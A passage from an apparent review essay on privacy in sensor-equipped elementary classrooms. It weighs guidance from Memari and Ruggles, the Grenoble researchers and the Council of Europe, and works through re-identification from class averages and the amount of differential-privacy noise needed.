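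Dessus (2022), one of the Grenoble researchers, later compared three kinds of sensing classroom in *Context-Aware Classrooms as Places for an Automated Analysis of Instructional Events*. He rates privacy compliance as high for rooms that react to simple behaviour, middling for rooms that analyse social interaction, and low for rooms that also try to capture people's own experience through gaze, emotion or bodily signals. This ranking seems right in general, but a system can intrude a good deal on a child's privacy while inferring hardly anything about the child's mind. His example of the first kind is a middle school class where software recognises the pupils' faces and sends an attendance report to the administration, and the Swedish regulator fined Skellefteå for a very similar trial.

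### The least-identifying sensor that works

Memari and Ruggles give the most detailed advice for elementary schools. Their main rule is to choose the "least-identifying effective modality", meaning the sensor that can do the job while revealing the least about who the children are. They advise against routine use of ordinary cameras and continuous sound recording.

A school might want to know how crowded its reading corner gets. A thermal array with 8 by 8 pixels, fixed above a room 8 metres square, would record each square metre as a single pixel. It could show that the corner was full of people without showing who they were. A camera could also measure crowding, but the rule excludes it because it would also show who was there and who was crying.

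Which sensor the rule allows depends on what the school wants to find out. If the school wants to know which children never visit the reading corner, the thermal array is no use, and the rule allows badges. If it wants to know who looks bored there, the rule points towards a camera. A vendor could follow the rule each time and still end up filming everyone, much as Wildflower turned to computer vision when its badges proved too weak. The rule therefore helps only after the school has justified what it wants to find out. Because the rule requires an "effective" sensor, it also excludes every sensor if none can tell whether a five-year-old is engaged.

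Memari and Ruggles also set out a procedure with eight phases:

1. Plan the system with teachers, parents, administrators and child representatives, and agree on its aims and limits.
2. Assess the risks, and write rules on consent, access and deletion.
3. Choose the least-identifying sensors that meet the aims.
4. Process the data on a computer in the classroom, over a secure network.
5. Build the software with privacy protections and automatic deletion.
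6. Label each result with its origin and the consent that covers it, so that auditors can trace it.
7. Test the system in a few classrooms, including its effects on the children.
8. Expand it, with regular audits and a committee that includes parents and teachers.

Discussing aims with parents before choosing equipment is sensible, and a school that did so would already be doing better than Brittan Elementary. But the procedure doesn't specify what result should end the project. The second phase includes a review of whether teaching needs the system, which could stop it. However, the school doesn't learn how children react until the seventh phase, when it has already paid for the sensors, network and software, and the next phase is expansion. The school could avoid this problem by writing down at the start what would make it give up. For example, it might decide to remove the sensors if teachers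 with the system noticed lonely children no sooner than teachers without it.

Their "minimal-risk" configuration applies all this to one room. It has an overhead thermal array, floor tiles that register footsteps, sensors for air, noise and light, and combined activity logs from the classroom's tablets. A computer in the room works out which areas are busy and how people move between them, and deletes the raw data within minutes or hours. The teacher sees participation summaries and engagement scores for areas of the room or the whole class, but nothing about any one child. Parents consent, children assent, independent auditors check who has looked at the data, and families can opt out without penalty.

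This is a great improvement on the example class, but much of the evidence for it comes from other settings. The floor study that Memari and Ruggles cite tracked walking at home, and the thermal study predicted how many people were in a building. Memari and Ruggles acknowledge that robust systems designed for and tested in elementary classrooms remain rare. Even harmless hardware can produce an invalid engagement score. If the software treats movement as a sign of engagement, a group listening quietly to a story may score lower than a group that is fighting.

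### Patients and pupils

Memari and Ruggles warn that adults have power over children in schools, where taking part "may feel compulsory", and they call for vigilance about coercion, stigmatising inferences and damage to trust. In support, they cite Martinez-Martin and colleagues' article on health care and a study of home care in Sweden. Neither studied schoolchildren, so the warning is an argument by analogy.

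*The Ethical, Care, and Client-Caregiver Relationship Impacts* (de Ruiter, Clisbee and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,260 written answers from care workers in the Swedish region of Halland. Many of the complaints were about phones, electronic records and digital locks, not ambient sensors. One worker feared that thieves could tell from the locks which people received home care. Another said that staff who signed the medication list outside the set time risked losing their permission to give medicines. The workers felt that the technology had come between them and their clients and moved control to the institution. Teachers may recognise these concerns, but the study didn't ask the clients, and de Ruiter and colleagues say its findings can't be generalised.

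The analogy with health care is limited because patients can do things that young pupils can't. A conscious adult in hospital can ask what a sensor is for, refuse it, complain to a doctor, or in most cases go home. Martinez-Martin and colleagues say that withdrawing must not affect a patient's care, and they can assume that the patient knows how to withdraw. A five-year-old can put a badge in a tray if somebody has provided one, but she can't choose to leave school.

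A child also spends much longer in school than a patient spends in intensive care. Six hours a day for 190 days a year is 1,140 hours, nearly 12 times as long as a four-day stay in intensive care (96 hours). The child and her classmates then return the next school year, so if they learn something embarrassing about her, she has to keep seeing them, whereas a patient will probably never see the others on his ward again.

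Martinez-Martin and colleagues want hospital patients to understand that the people caring for them are not the research team and will not label the recordings. A classroom can't separate these roles the way a hospital can. In the example class, the woman who ties a child's shoelaces also fastens his badge and reads his rating.

Some patients are in a weaker position than any healthy five-year-old. A sedated patient can't refuse anything, and one Swedish care worker wrote that many clients were cognitively impaired and didn't understand what was happening digitally. Others have to decide for them, as parents do for children. But monitoring in intensive care may save the patient's life, while nobody has shown that an engagement score benefits a child. Research hospitals also have ethics boards to question new projects, and few primary schools have anything similar.

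Most of these differences make monitoring harder to justify in a school than in a hospital. The warning about coercion, stigma and trust is therefore sound, even though its citations don't establish it. The Skellefteå decision and the interviews with Israeli pupils support it better because they concern schools.

### What class-level data leaves unsolved

The table compares the main recommendations on six concerns. For SWAMI, it covers only the general recommendations. A dash means the recommendations contain nothing specific on that concern.

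| Concern | SWAMI | Hospital guidance | DELICATE | Grenoble rules | Minimal-risk configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Some prohibitions | Refusal doesn't affect care | Opting out has no consequences | — | Opting out has no penalty |
| Covert collection | Transparency by default | Explain the sensors and remind people | Explain what, why and for how long | — | Informed consent and audits |
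| Child's refusal | — | Patients may withdraw | Students may opt out | — | Assent, but no way to leave one child out |
| Parental permission | — | — | — | — | Required |
| Stigma | — | Check for bias between groups | Anonymise and aggregate | Whole-class reports, no high-stakes decisions | Reports on areas or the class |
| Trust | Reliable systems | Openness, and attention to the clinical relationship | Openness about privacy concerns | Delayed feedback, no staff appraisal | Joint planning |

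Technical measures do most for stigma. If the software never produces a rating for a particular child, next year's teacher can't read it in her file. The protection is weaker than it looks, though, because a class is small. Suppose the dashboard shows an average engagement score of 70 for 20 children. A girl leaves for the dentist, and the average for the remaining 19 rises to 72. If nobody else's score has changed, hers was

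20 × 70 − 19 × 72 = 32

Real scores fluctuate constantly, so one calculation like this proves little. But a teacher who sees the average rise whenever a certain boy is ill will conclude that he scores below average. Reports on areas of the room also reveal information about an individual if only one child is in the book corner.

There is a mathematical remedy called differential privacy, which Memari and Ruggles recommend where it is applicable. The software adds random noise to each published figure, so that one child's data hardly changes what anyone sees. If scores run from 0 to 100, one child out of 20 can move the class average by up to 100/20 = 5 points. The usual method draws the noise from a distribution (the Laplace distribution) whose standard deviation is

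√2 × 5 / ε

The school chooses ε, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 1 and 20 children, the noise has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a true average of 70 could easily appear as 63 or 77. With 1,000 children, the same protection would need noise of only about 0.14 points. Each new figure also reveals a little more about the children, so a dashboard that updates every minute needs far more noise than one that updates once a term. The noise needed to protect 20 children properly may leave the teacher with very little information.

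A class average also identifies the teacher. The Grenoble rules therefore exclude staff appraisal. Memari and Ruggles want schools to prohibit uses such as commercial profiling and "predictive discipline", but their list doesn't mention appraisal, so a head teacher could follow their configuration and still compare two teachers by their classes' engagement scores.

Children have to attend whether the software reports a class average or results for each named child. Anonymity therefore helps with coercion only by making what the school compels less intrusive, and only to the extent that the data is really anonymous.

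Anonymous sensing makes refusal harder in one respect. Families are supposed to be able to opt out under the minimal-risk configuration, but a floor that can't tell children apart can't exclude one of them. To leave a girl out, the school would have to switch off the floor, keep her off it, or give her a tag, which would make her the only child the system could identify. A badge reveals much more than a floor tile, but a child can take it off. Bioethics Today's *Ambient Intelligence as a Public Good in Healthcare* proposes a broader test than the least-identifying rule, preferring options with "fewer infringements on liberty, privacy, and justice" for the same benefit. Under this test, the freedom to refuse counts separately from privacy, so a school can at least take into account that the floor is harder to refuse than the badge.

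Floor sensors are also easy to hide. Memari and Ruggles describe some that sit beneath the flooring, so a school using them would have to keep reminding people that they are there.

Parents may also lose some of their say. Martinez-Martin and colleagues note that the main American health privacy rule doesn't restrict the use of deidentified information, and European data protection law doesn't apply to truly anonymous data. A vendor that anonymises data at the source might therefore argue that it needs nobody's permission, and legally it might sometimes be right. But parents can object to software scoring their child's class even if nobody can identify their child, so the school should still ask them.

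### The Council of Europe, and whether schools comply

The Council of Europe has approached the subject through law rather than sensor design. In November 2020 the committee for Convention 108, its data protection treaty, adopted non-binding guidelines for governments, schools and companies on children's data in education. The guidelines recognise that unequal power makes consent an unreliable basis for processing pupils' data. Under them, schools should not process biometric data routinely, and profiling of children should be allowed only exceptionally. This is more useful on coercion than anything in the Grenoble rules, which would let a university record a whole class provided that it blurred everyone. The guidelines offer less help with engineering decisions, such as whether a school should buy a thermal array.

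Persson went further in her report for the same committee a year earlier. She thought some uses of children's data interfere so much with their development that children should not encounter them in education at all. In SWAMI's terms, this is an argument for opacity. She also quotes an EU expert group that wanted children to have a "free unmonitored space of development" and a "clean slate" of stored data when they grow up. The unmonitored space is probably the more important of the two, because deleting everything at 18 would do little for a child whose teachers had treated her as a problem since she was five.

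There is little evidence that schools follow any of this guidance. No published study seems to have checked how many comply with the Council of Europe's guidelines, or whether any school has taken a classroom system through all eight of Memari and Ruggles' phases. The closest evidence is about ordinary cameras. *Smart technology in the classroom* (Garshi, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research that found schools with CCTV breaking the UK's Data Protection Act of 1998, which Parliament has since replaced, but gives no figure for how many. The review also isn't always careful. It says that 1.28 million British secondary schools had been fingerprinted, presumably meaning pupils.

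Other evidence supports this but isn't conclusive. Few of the studies in Fütterer and colleagues' review reported any privacy protections, but these were research projects, and some may have had protections they didn't mention. Regulators found serious failings at Skellefteå and Chelmer Valley, but they investigate schools they have reason to worry about, so these cases can't show how common such failings are. Persson thought safeguards within schools could be very weak, and respect for children's rights depended largely on companies and enforcement by regulators. She runs a group that campaigns on the subject, though it is hard to find anyone who argues the opposite.

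Even a conscientious school might struggle to build the minimal-risk configuration, because it would need someone who could secure a network of sensors, set the level of noise on a dashboard, and notice when the software's accuracy began to slip. Garshi and colleagues call for clear rules about who is accountable for the technology in a classroom, and point out that parents and teachers can't be expected to understand all its technical details. A primary school with a part-time technician would in practice have to ask the vendor whether the system was following the guidance. An inspector who could test the system without the vendor's help would give parents a much more reliable answer.
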